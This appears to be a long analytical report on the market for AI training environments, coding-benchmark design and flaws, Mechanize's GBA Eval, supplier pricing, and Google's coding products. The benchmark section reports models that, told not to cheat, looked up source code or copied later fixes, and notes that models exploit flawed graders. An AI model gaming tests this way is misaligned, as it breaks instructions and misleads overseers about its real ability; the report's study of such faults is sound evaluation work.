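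### From single features to whole programs

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, ran an experiment close to the founders' proposal. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model on 5,545 tasks from 3,185 open-source codebases. To make a task, an agent finds a working feature, deletes its core code and describes what the feature should do. It then runs the original code on a range of inputs and turns the results into tests. The tests must not check details that the description leaves open, such as the wording of an error message. This is replication training on single features, with a median solution of 142 lines, far smaller than the month-long projects the founders had in mind.

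The model improved on all five outside benchmarks. Its pass rate rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, a set of repair tasks, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through typed commands. On ProgramBench, it passed at least 95% of the tests for 21.5% of programs, up from 4.5%, although it had been trained only on single features.

Late in training, the model also made about 40 searches and file reads before its first edit, up from 27, and ran a wider range of checks on finished work. Attempts in which it wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than other attempts at the same task. This is only a correlation, but varied training should encourage general habits such as checking one's work.

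So practice on varied code carries over to other software work. The founders had predicted a model that could adapt to entirely new tasks, but all five benchmarks are about software. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between adding tasks under fixed rules and building environments with new rules, and warns that agents' performance often collapses when the rules change. The CodeMidas tasks differ in subject and programming language, but the agent always reads files, edits them and runs commands.

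*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the type of exercise. One copy of a small Llama model was trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems, and another on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments, each requiring a different kind of reasoning about code. The second copy did better on maths tests, which its training problems didn't cover, and on contest problems when it had ten tries at each. This gives the founders' view some support, but maths is close to programming, and the experiment used only four environments, not thousands.

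### What a bad task costs

Two months after the first essay, the founders turned from the number of tasks to their quality in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). They started from the price of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. xAI charged $15 per million output tokens, so hardware used to generate training attempts could have earned about that much instead. The founders assumed 64 attempts at each task, as in DeepSeek-R1's training, and five uses of each task across research and production runs.

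| Tokens per attempt | One training run | Five runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 (SWE-bench Verified) | $19 | $96 |
| 100,000 (leading training tasks, August 2025) | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 (forecast for August 2026) | $480 | $2,400 |

The forecast rests on Epoch AI's observation that transcripts were getting about five times longer each year. The founders argued that data and computing power are complements, so too little of one wastes the other. They compared using a $100 task in a $2,400 training process to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. They concluded that spending much less than $500 on a task was already inefficient, and that within a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task.

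But even the best tyres cost far less than a Ferrari. The argument shows that a lab shouldn't buy useless tasks to save a little money, not that it should spend as much on tasks as on computing power.

A good task is worth more to a lab that can't easily recognise bad ones. Suppose half of all $100 tasks are useless and the lab spends $2,400 training on each task, useful or not. Each useful task then costs 2 × ($100 + $2,400) = $5,000, so a supplier whose tasks always work could charge up to $2,600. The lab could instead have a model attempt each task four times before training, at $7.50 an attempt. If that exposes every useless task, each useful one costs 2 × ($100 + $30) + $2,400 = $2,660, and the reliable supplier can charge only $260.

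| Useful share of the $100 tasks | Most a reliable task is worth without screening | Most it is worth with screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | $2,600 | $260 |
| 1 in 10 | $22,600 | $1,300 |

Four attempts can show whether a task is about the right difficulty, but they are less likely to reveal a subtle flaw in the grader. A model may find such a flaw only after many more attempts, then learn to exploit it. A task like this does more harm than the table includes, because it makes the model worse. The founders' argument is strongest for these flaws.

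Their estimate of the computing cost was reasonable. Vals AI lists the cost per attempt at a ProgramBench task as $2.87 for GPT-6.1 Sol, $11.57 for GPT-6 Astra and $68.05 for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with $7.50 in the essay. With 64 attempts and five runs, the Vals AI figures come to about $900, $3,700 and $21,800 per task, compared with $2,400 in the essay. All these figures use customer prices, which include a profit margin. If the price is three times what the computing costs a lab, the essay's $2,400 falls to $800. The lab loses the full price only if customers would otherwise have bought the capacity.

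The two essays' figures are also hard to reconcile unless tasks get very long. Ten thousand years, counted around the clock, is about 88 million hours. If each task took a person an eight-hour day, labs would need 11 million tasks, which would cost $26 billion at $2,400 each. At the same price per task, month-long tasks of 160 hours would cost about $1.3 billion in total.

### Throwing away nine tasks in ten

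Research from 2026 supports the founders on quality. Ye and colleagues also trained their model on about 8,000 tasks that had not gone through cleaning, consistency checks or filtering. The scores on DeepSWE and on 200 CodeMidas tasks that they had kept out of training were:

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | Held-out CodeMidas tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| 8,000 unfiltered | 17.1% | 40.2% |
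| 1,000 filtered | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 filtered | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545 filtered | 21.7% | 44.7% |

The first 1,000 filtered tasks produced about two-thirds of the total gain on DeepSWE and did at least as well as 8,000 unfiltered tasks. Adding more filtered tasks continued to improve results, but by less per task on average.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that tasks no attempt solved were much more often badly made than other tasks. Filtering for quality improved an internal version of Alibaba's Qwen model on two benchmarks and left its score on SWE-bench Verified about the same.

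The founders had also expected labs to seek quality by moving from automatic generation and low-paid contractors to full-time experts who spend months on the work. CodeMidas is a counterexample, because AI agents both made and checked its tasks. The tests had to fail twice on the code with the gap and pass four times on the original. One agent searched for traces of the deleted code, and another read trial solutions to check whether the tests had graded them correctly. The last filter kept only tasks that a strong model sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

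Other teams generate many tasks and discard most of them. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a pool of 36,884 candidates, of which 21,681 could be built and graded reliably. The team kept the 2,699 (7% of the pool) that a model solved one, two or three times in four attempts. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a similar cut, from 59,136 tasks to about 6,000 for training, partly because some tasks required too many tests. If one task in ten is kept, a reliable task is worth up to $1,300 in the calculation above, or less if the automatic tasks cost under $100 each.

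These results compare filtered tasks with unfiltered ones, so expert-made tasks might still do better than both. A filter can't add difficulty that the generator never produced. Deleting a feature from a repository isn't enough to create the tasks the founders imagined, such as running a mock online shop or fixing a large distributed system under heavy load.

They may still have expected too much from quality. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* mocks the idea that labs have used poor environments and will see a big jump once they get good ones. Its author no longer expected a rapid scale-up of RL on software tasks to push AI progress far above its trend. In the Xiaomi experiment, the full filtered set beat the unfiltered tasks by 4.6 percentage points on DeepSWE, 4.5 on the held-out tasks and only 0.6 on SWE-bench Pro. These gains are well worth having but smaller than a GPT-3 moment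 would bring.

### How coding benchmarks go wrong

SWE-bench accepts a bug-fixing task if the tests fail on the original code and pass on the developers' fix. Builders of training tasks use the same check on thousands of tasks, according to *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026). The check proves that the tests accept one correct solution, but the tests may reject others. In the discount example, the developers might have added a function called apply_once, and their test might call it by name. An agent that fixed the fault without creating apply_once would then fail, even though the function wasn't mentioned in the bug report.

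SWE-bench Verified, from 2024, was meant to exclude tasks with this fault. OpenAI audited some of its tasks that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that nearly 60% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training and said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

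The 60% applies only to the audited tasks, and tasks that models fail are more likely than others to be faulty. Faulty tasks matter most when comparing the best models. Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu note in their post on GBA Eval that these models' scores had clustered around 80%. If 60% of the remaining 20% of tasks were faulty, a model that solved every task correctly would score about 88%. A model that had memorized the developers' fixes could score higher still, so the top few points might reflect memorization more than skill.

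Agents can also look up answers by searching a repository's history or copying a fix from a later release of the same software. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* reports that models consistently copied later fixes on its Senior SWE-bench, so Snorkel removed five tasks from the score. Yang, Lieret and colleagues gave four models internet access on ProgramBench and told them not to cheat. For the three stronger models, a panel of nine AI judges flagged 20% to 36% of attempts, mostly because the agent had looked up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks. The team decided to block internet access instead of relying on detection.

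Vague instructions can raise or lower scores. If an agent has to guess what a hidden test requires, the score partly measures guessing. If an AI model grades the work against loose criteria, two reasonable readings of those criteria can produce very different scores, and Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu say agents often get credit they haven't earned. They suspect such faults explain why newer models did not improve on parts of the APEX-SWE benchmark while users saw large improvements, though they accept that this is not hard evidence.

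*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that a training task can run without errors and still be too vague. Its team discarded tasks that failed a review by AI judges, one of which checked whether the tests enforced the requested behaviour. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* instead repairs the task description rather than the tests, because the problem usually starts with something the bug report left out.

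In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), one author writes the tests and another writes the reference solution, both from the same specification, so the tests can't simply copy details of the solution. After a human review, four coding models attempt each task, and the reviewers look for faults that only a new solution would expose.

Replication tasks avoid much of this vagueness when the agent can run the original program. On ProgramBench, an agent that is unsure what its program should print can run the original to find out. An audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used an option missing from the documentation. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) rates rewards from running code as the most dependable kind, ahead of measures such as similarity to a known solution.

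### A Game Boy Advance from scratch

Mechanize released GBA Eval on 2 May 2026 to show what a carefully graded task looks like. An agent has to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, Nintendo's handheld console from 2001, reportedly within 24 hours. An emulator imitates a machine's hardware so its games can run on another computer. The agent writes in the programming language Rust, and its code has to compile to WebAssembly, a format that runs in web browsers.

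Without a human player, a computer could check whether a game plays properly by comparing the picture with one from an emulator known to be good. But many games place enemies or items at random, so two perfect emulators might show different pictures, and the grader would mark a correct one as wrong.

The Game Boy Advance doesn't have this problem because it has no source of randomness of its own, such as a clock that keeps the time of day or analogue controls. Its games seem random because they depend on the exact timing of button presses. A player who presses Start on frame 201 instead of frame 200 might meet a different enemy, but anyone who repeats every press on the same frame gets exactly the same game. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, sometimes use this to plan lucky outcomes in advance.

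Mechanize therefore recorded button presses that, for example, complete the first few levels of a game. The grader plays the recording on both the agent's emulator and Mesen2, an open-source emulator with a reputation for accuracy, and compares the pictures on every frame. The console shows about 60 frames a second, so one minute of play gives about 3,600 comparisons. Mechanize left the core of Mesen2 unchanged and added only the code to feed in button presses and advance it one frame at a time. The tests exclude the few games whose cartridges contain hardware that can add randomness, such as the sunlight sensor in Boktai.

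This test is demanding because if the agent's emulator registers a button press one frame late, the game may place an enemy somewhere else, and many later frames could fail to match.

Hobbyists had used recordings in this way before. Developers usually tested emulators with small programs that each exercise one behaviour of the hardware, and checked that games start. *GB TAS Verification as Test Automation for Gambatte Speedrun*, by tikevin83, proposed adding speedrun recordings that also work on a real Game Boy. Mechanize uses another emulator, Mesen2, as the standard. This is easier to automate, but any mistake in Mesen2 then counts as correct, so an agent that imitated the real console more faithfully would lose points.

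The overall score is a weighted sum of three section scores, according to Epoch AI. Replay, the frame-by-frame comparison, has the largest weight. Procedural tests run small programs that exercise particular parts of the hardware, and audio tests compare the sound. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half the games work.

Partial credit makes the task more useful for training. Suppose four attempts score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The average is 0.45, so their advantages are −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15, and the model learns from all of them. If only a perfect emulator earned points, all four would score zero and the model would learn nothing. But with partial credit, an agent can earn points without getting closer to a working emulator. For example, a blank emulator would match Mesen2 on any frame where the game shows a black screen, so the scoring has to discount such matches.

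### One task, ten models

CodeSOTA's *GBA Eval* lists early scores for ten models. Five of them were also in the first ProgramBench results, which allows a comparison:

| Model | GBA Eval, overall score | ProgramBench, programs with at least 95% of tests passed (May 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 3.0% |
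| GPT-5.4 | 32% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | not tested |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0% | not tested |

Google's two models scored 7% and 1%, far behind those from OpenAI and Anthropic. CodeSOTA, which sells training environments, takes the wide spread in scores as a sign that training on the task could still improve a lab's model. That doesn't quite follow, because a model that scores 0% every time learns nothing from the task.

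Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the ranking may not reflect general ability in software engineering. The ProgramBench column supports their warning. Sonnet 4.6 beat both Opus models at building an emulator but did worse than either across 200 programs. GPT-5.4 reached 32% on GBA Eval but got no ProgramBench program to the 95% mark. Mechanize thinks a full benchmark would include many tasks from the whole life of a piece of software, such as writing tests, debugging and working in large existing codebases. Building the emulator could be one of those tasks.

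The early scores are also a poor guide to newer models. On ProgramBench, the best model passed at least 95% of tests on 3% of programs in May and on 65% in October.

Neither benchmark grades how well the agent has written its code. Yang, Lieret and colleagues found that models tend to put a whole program into one file and write longer functions than human programmers do.

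## The market for training environments (September 2025 to July 2026)

AI labs build some of their RL tasks themselves and buy the rest. In September 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year, as Barber and Denain recount. OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on environments and human experts together, and $8 billion by 2030, according to ForkLog. The labs' actual spending may have differed.

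The labs wanted so many tasks because RL was producing much of their progress. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and they attribute all of OpenAI's gains over 18 months to post-training. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster who invested in Mechanize.)

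As labs moved beyond maths and code, they wanted agents that could order food on a website or update a sales database. An agent can only practise these tasks on a working copy of the software. Making such copies is slow, routine engineering, so labs paid other companies to do much of it.

Scale AI, which sold human-made training data and had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, had also just lost most of its customers. After Meta absorbed most of the company in 2025, several other labs largely stopped buying from it because Meta could have seen which data they wanted most.

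### Who sells to whom

By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35 startups selling environments. Almost all were early-stage, with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Mechanize specialised in software engineering, while others, such as Fleet and Deeptune, built copies of office software.

Older data firms, including Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, also moved into this market. They had mainly supplied people to write and grade answers for AI models. One founder told Barber and Denain that their advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a lab could hire. They are also much bigger than the startups. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Environments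 account for only part of that, and the figure presumably includes what Mercor pays its contractors.

Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies. It is often a new company's first customer. OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. Researchers on separate teams at Google DeepMind choose their own environments, mostly for coding and computer use. Newer labs buy environments too, and Kourabi and Patel think Surge also sells to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai.

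### Prices

A contract usually covers the simulated software, the tasks and the graders. For specialised work, the seller or a data firm hires professionals such as accountants or doctors to design the tasks, write model solutions and specify what earns a reward. Anthropic requires most of its suppliers to build to its technical standards, apparently because so many suppliers are hard to manage.

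Barber and Denain collected these prices in early 2026, mostly from interviews. The figure for a website copy comes from SemiAnalysis.

| What the lab buys | Reported price |
| --- | --- |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A supplier's contract | often $100,000 to several million dollars a quarter |

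The tasks can easily cost more than the software they run in. A copied website may support hundreds of tasks, and 200 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $200,000, ten times the $20,000 price of the site. The lab can reuse the site for later models, but it has to replace tasks once they become too easy for its models. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, according to Kourabi and Patel. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million, less than 1% of a billion-dollar budget.

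Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A lab may pay that to stop its rivals from training on the same tasks. A seller earns more from one exclusive sale at four times the ordinary price than from ordinary sales to three labs. Kourabi and Patel report that most of the startups work under exclusive contracts, possibly for this reason.

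### A week of an engineer's time

Mechanize employed about 20 people when it posted one of its early job advertisements and about 35 by August 2026. The company doesn't name its customers, and its job advertisement *Senior Software Engineer* describes them only as "the leading AI labs".

Mechanize chose to make a small number of expensive tasks. One engineer spends about a week on each task, from the first idea to the finished grader, according to a RuntimeWire report cited by The Next Web. Most of that week goes into making the grader fair, consistent and hard to cheat.

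These engineers are expensive. In May 2025 Mechanize offered its first product engineer $300,000 to $600,000 a year in salary and equity. By August 2026 it was advertising salaries of $300,000 to $400,000, plus equity and a bonus, for software engineers, and $500,000 for senior engineers and for a researcher to build tests for misaligned behaviour. The advertisement for senior engineers asked for two to ten years of software experience but did not ask for any in machine learning. In another listing, with a base salary of $350,000, Mechanize said its top performers could earn more than that in bonuses.

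At a salary of $300,000 to $400,000 a year, a task that takes an engineer a week costs $6,000 to $8,000 in salary alone. If Mechanize charged $2,000, the top of the usual range, it would have to sell each task to three or four labs to cover the engineer's pay. An exclusive buyer paying four or five times that price would barely cover the cost. Mechanize therefore probably charges well above the usual range, closer to the $20,000 that Barber and Denain's interviewees considered rare. That would fit the founders' argument that labs waste computing power on cheap tasks.

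This method also limits how much the company can produce. If 25 of its 35 staff each finished a task a week for 50 weeks, they would make 1,250 tasks a year. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub to train one model, V3.2. At that rate, Mechanize would need almost 20 years to make that many, so its business depends on labs valuing each of its tasks far more than a task produced in bulk.

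### $9.1 million for 1.8% of the company

On 24 April 2026 Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, including the new money. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* names the investors as Marco Mascorro, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Devendra Chaplot, an AI researcher. The Next Web mentions Nat Friedman, Patrick Collison and Dwarkesh Patel in connection with the round, but the founders had already listed them as backers a year earlier.

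If all the money went into new shares, the investors' $9.1 million bought about 1.8% of the company (9.1 ÷ 500), and the founders, staff and earlier backers kept the rest. The $500 million valuation is the price of that small stake scaled up to the whole company, so it doesn't show that anyone would have paid that much for all of Mechanize.

The round was also small for a company with such high salaries. Paying 35 people $300,000 each would cost $10.5 million a year, more than the round raised. Mechanize must have earned a fair amount from customers, had money left from earlier investors, or expected to raise more soon.

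Investors were paying high prices elsewhere in the market too. The Information reported in April that Fleet was in talks to raise at least $50 million at a valuation of about $750 million, more than seven times its previous one. Fleet had over $60 million in annualized revenue (its latest quarter multiplied by four), so its valuation was about 12 times revenue. Mechanize would have needed about $40 million a year to justify a $500 million valuation at the same multiple. At 1,250 tasks a year, it would have had to earn $32,000 from each, perhaps by selling the same task to several labs. Mechanize's investors were probably paying for expected growth or for the team, as well as for current sales.

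### The case that good environments are scarce

Brendan Foody, the head of Mercor, argues that RL can now teach a model almost any task that somebody can clearly define and score. He concludes in *Mercor to acquire Deeptune* (Foody, 2026) that environments have become the main constraint. He sells environments, but some of Barber and Denain's interviewees on both sides of the market also described a shortage of good ones. A researcher at one lab complained that sellers commonly use AI to write buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. One founder said that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the quality labs required kept his company from earning more.

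Another founder said that finding experts is easier for a seller than managing them, checking their work and making sure they aren't getting a chatbot to do it. A new competitor can't solve those harder problems just by raising money.

Fleet's annualized revenue grew from $1 million in late 2025, according to The Information's source, to more than $60 million the following spring. That rate is about $15 million a quarter, which a few large contracts could supply, so it is better evidence of demand at a few labs than of a broad market.

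Mercor's customers apparently stayed after hackers took an estimated four terabytes of its data in March 2026. A lawsuit alleges that the stolen data included passport scans and interview recordings. Mercor's founder, Brendan Foody, says every leading lab has since bought more from the company, and that its annualized revenue doubled to $2 billion in four months. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, writes that this shows either remarkable loyalty or a lack of alternatives at that scale. Foody was seeking investors at the time, so he had a reason to present the recovery favourably.

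Labs can afford to pay more for environments. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026, so even a billion dollars for environments would be modest by comparison.

### The case that the business won't last

High prices also give labs a reason to do the work themselves. OpenAI is building its own human data team, partly to avoid paying suppliers' profit margins, and xAI has hired its own tutors since it launched. A founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". Labs also want secrecy, because ordering a particular kind of task shows the supplier what a lab is trying to improve.

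Some buyers already have material that suppliers lack. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn its users' work into training tasks. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Maps, so it doesn't have to pay anyone to copy them, and it can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Kourabi and Patel think internal politics has made it harder for Google to use this advantage.

Automatically produced tasks threaten the cheaper sellers first. SWE-rebench, a public collection of Python tasks, started with about 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. A language model worked out how to install each program. Automatic filters, including SWE-bench's before-and-after test check, cut the collection to 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the total. SWE-smith creates more tasks by having a model put bugs into working code and keeping the bugs that break a test.

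Both methods need code that already has tests, and most of the tasks they produce are much smaller than Mechanize's. Kourabi and Patel believe that AI companies are buying defunct startups for their private code, so suitable code may be scarce too. But building an environment is itself software engineering, so a model that learned everything Mechanize wants to teach could do much of its engineers' work.

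The sellers also depend on very few buyers. AI model makers provided about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, roughly $559 million. A startup with only two customers could lose half its sales if one left. Kourabi and Patel say Anthropic probably wants many competing suppliers so that some kinds of environment become cheap and interchangeable. Investors help fund this competition by covering the losses of startups that charge too little. Chinese investors are also trying to set up suppliers that would undercut Western prices.

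The evidence for a shortage is strongest up to mid-2026, when labs were buying quickly and complaining about quality. It doesn't show that the shortage will last. Mechanize was better protected than a company that copies websites, because its tasks were harder to produce automatically, but it still had to keep finding new weaknesses in models that were improving quickly.

### Mercor buys Deeptune

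Some sellers responded by combining. On 9 July 2026 Mercor announced that it was acquiring Deeptune, a New York startup that had built copies of hundreds of business applications. The deal would bring together Mercor's experts, who write tasks and graders, and Deeptune's software, in which agents attempt the tasks. Mercor was already a Deeptune customer and was to take on the startup's whole team.

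Deeptune had raised $43 million less than four months earlier, when it had about 20 employees (Lazarus, 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A*). Foody invested in that round himself and told Fortune that a possible acquisition was "in a lot of ways the main motivation".

Mercor's purchase of Deeptune can support either view of the market. Mercor had a $10 billion valuation and could have hired engineers to copy office software, so the purchase suggests that a good team is hard to assemble. But Deeptune had plenty of new money and still gave up its independence, perhaps because it expected trouble competing with larger suppliers. The price might have helped to settle this, but the companies didn't disclose it. Riley (2026) noted in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that Mercor was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20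 billion.

Investors also kept funding independent sellers. In the same week, Bespoke Labs raised $40 million from investors including insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Plato, which builds simulated workplaces, raised $16 million in October with backing from Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman.

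## Google's trouble with AI coding (2025 to August 2026)

By 2026 Google's rivals were earning billions of dollars from coding agents, the kind of product that Mechanize's tasks help to train. Anthropic opened its agent, Claude Code, to the public in May 2025. By February 2026 Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, over twice the rate at the start of January (Anthropic 2026). That was about 18% of Anthropic's total of $14 billion a year. Coding's share of the total was higher, because developers also use Claude through other companies' tools, including one of Google's.

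Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The company did not break this down by product. FutureSearch cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex together were earning $24 billion a year by November. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, so it has a reason to be optimistic about this market. Even if the true figure were half that, the $1.5 billion Google discussed paying in the Mechanize deal would equal only about six weeks of the two products' sales.

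Coding agents bring in so much revenue partly because they use so much computing power. Companies on Claude's enterprise plan spend an average of less than $75 a month on each person who doesn't use it for coding, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). A single ProgramBench attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 costs $68.

Codex grew quickly too. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) in early March that it had 1.6 million weekly users, and OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that the number had passed 5 million by June. In July OpenAI announced 10 million users, but that total included ChatGPT Work, a new agent for office tasks. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) notes that the figure counts users, not paid subscriptions.

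Labs were also turning their coding agents into products for people who weren't developers. Anthropic built Cowork, which organises files and drafts documents, on the same technology as Claude Code. In June, about a fifth of Codex's users were office workers other than developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. A lab with a weak coding agent therefore risked having a weak office agent too.

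Google can still make money when a customer prefers Claude Code to Google's own tools, because it owns part of Anthropic, supplies some of the chips Anthropic uses and sells Claude through its cloud business.

### Gemini's scores against its rivals

Google was not behind when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The table shows Google's own test results, taken from Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro page, Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 3.5 Flash, its "strongest" coding model yet* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). SWE-bench Pro is a harder set of repository tasks than SWE-bench Verified.

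| Date and test | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025, SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 3 Pro, 76.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 77.2% | GPT-5.1, 76.3% |
| November 2025, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 54.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 42.8% | GPT-5.1, 47.6% |
| May 2026, SWE-bench Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 55.1% | Claude Opus 4.7, 64.3% | GPT-5.5, 58.6% |
| May 2026, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 76.2% | Claude Opus 4.7, 66.1% | GPT-5.5, 78.2% |
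| July 2026, SWE-bench Pro | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 58.7% | Claude Sonnet 5, 63.2% | GPT-5.6 Luna, 62.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro was about level with its rivals at fixing bugs and well ahead at command-line tasks. Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, about a week later.

Google's November results also include LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming-contest problems. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2,439 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1,418, a huge difference on this scale. Yet Sonnet was slightly better at fixing bugs in real repositories. Evidently, a model can excel at short, self-contained puzzles without having a matching advantage at the work customers pay coding agents to do.

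The same split appeared in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It ranked first on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, with 57 points against 53 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51 for GPT-5.2. But *Gemini Takes the Lead* notes that it ranked only seventh for coding on Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The model also scored 40% on GDPval-AA, a test of agents doing office work, while Anthropic's cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 57%.

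Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, closed much of the gap with GPT-5.5 on office work. Artificial Analysis also rates models on GDPval-AA with Elo scores, in which the difference between two models' scores gives the share of comparisons each is expected to win. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* (2026) lists 1,769 for GPT-5.5, 1,656 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1,314 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February. By the usual formula, GPT-5.5 would win about 93% of comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 66% with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

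Coding improved less. On SWE-bench Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.9 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.2 points lower than Claude Opus 4.7. It ranked tenth in Arena's web development category and scored 7% on Mechanize's GBA Eval, where GPT-5.5 scored 53%.

Flash models are Google's smaller, cheaper line, so comparing them with Anthropic's Opus is somewhat unfair. The July comparison is fairer because it covers models sold at broadly similar prices to Gemini 3.6 Flash. All three models from other companies scored higher than Google's on SWE-bench Pro, including xAI's Grok 4.5 at 64.7%. GPT-5.6 Luna beat Gemini 3.6 Flash by four points and cost less for both input and output.

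### Antigravity and the end of Gemini CLI

Google's main product for developers was Antigravity, which it launched alongside Gemini 3 Pro. A developer can edit code by hand with suggestions from a model, or open a second screen and give whole tasks to several agents at once. An agent asked for a new feature can write the code, run the program and test the feature in a browser. It then returns plans, screenshots and recordings so the developer can check the work without reading every command. Google (2025) offered Antigravity free to individuals and let them choose Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Gemini.

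Gergely (2026), in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, thought the first version of Antigravity was close to a clone of Windsurf, a coding tool whose leaders Google had hired in July 2025. In May 2026 Google released Antigravity 2.0, which replaced the code editor with a chat window for directing agents and looked to him like a copy of the Codex app. Google kept the old editor as a separate program, but when he installed the new version beside it, an update replaced the editor with a second copy of the new version.

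Other users complained to Google about bugs, and about using up a day's allowance on a $100-a-month plan within minutes. Gergely also spotted a folder named "Codex" in the launch video and took it as a hint that Antigravity's developers were using OpenAI's tool. The folder is weak evidence of that, though it is embarrassing for Google.

At the same time, Google retired Gemini CLI, an open-source agent that runs in a command window. Willison (2026) reported that it would stop working with Google's subscriptions on 18 June and that a closed-source Antigravity version would replace it. Google gave users no way to transfer their settings. Gergely expected most of them to leave for other companies' products because Google replaces its developer tools every six to twelve months.

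He is one reviewer, and his article gives no usage figures. But these are faults of product design and planning, which a better-trained model would not fix.

### Three missed dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro, a competitor to the latest large models from Anthropic and OpenAI, at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. Google missed that date and then another in mid-July. By 13 August the model had missed three release dates, according to *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026). Google told Fortune that it was testing the model, and it had already begun training Gemini 4. Google DeepMind's later list of announcements goes from the Flash models straight to Gemini 4, so Google seems to have skipped 3.5 Pro.

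Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from anonymous sources. Three current DeepMind employees and one former employee spoke to Fortune for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Three engineers blamed the delay on Google's failure to make coding a priority. One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat while rivals worked on agents. "They dropped the ball a little bit," the engineer said, adding that by the time a company notices, months have passed and catching up becomes political.

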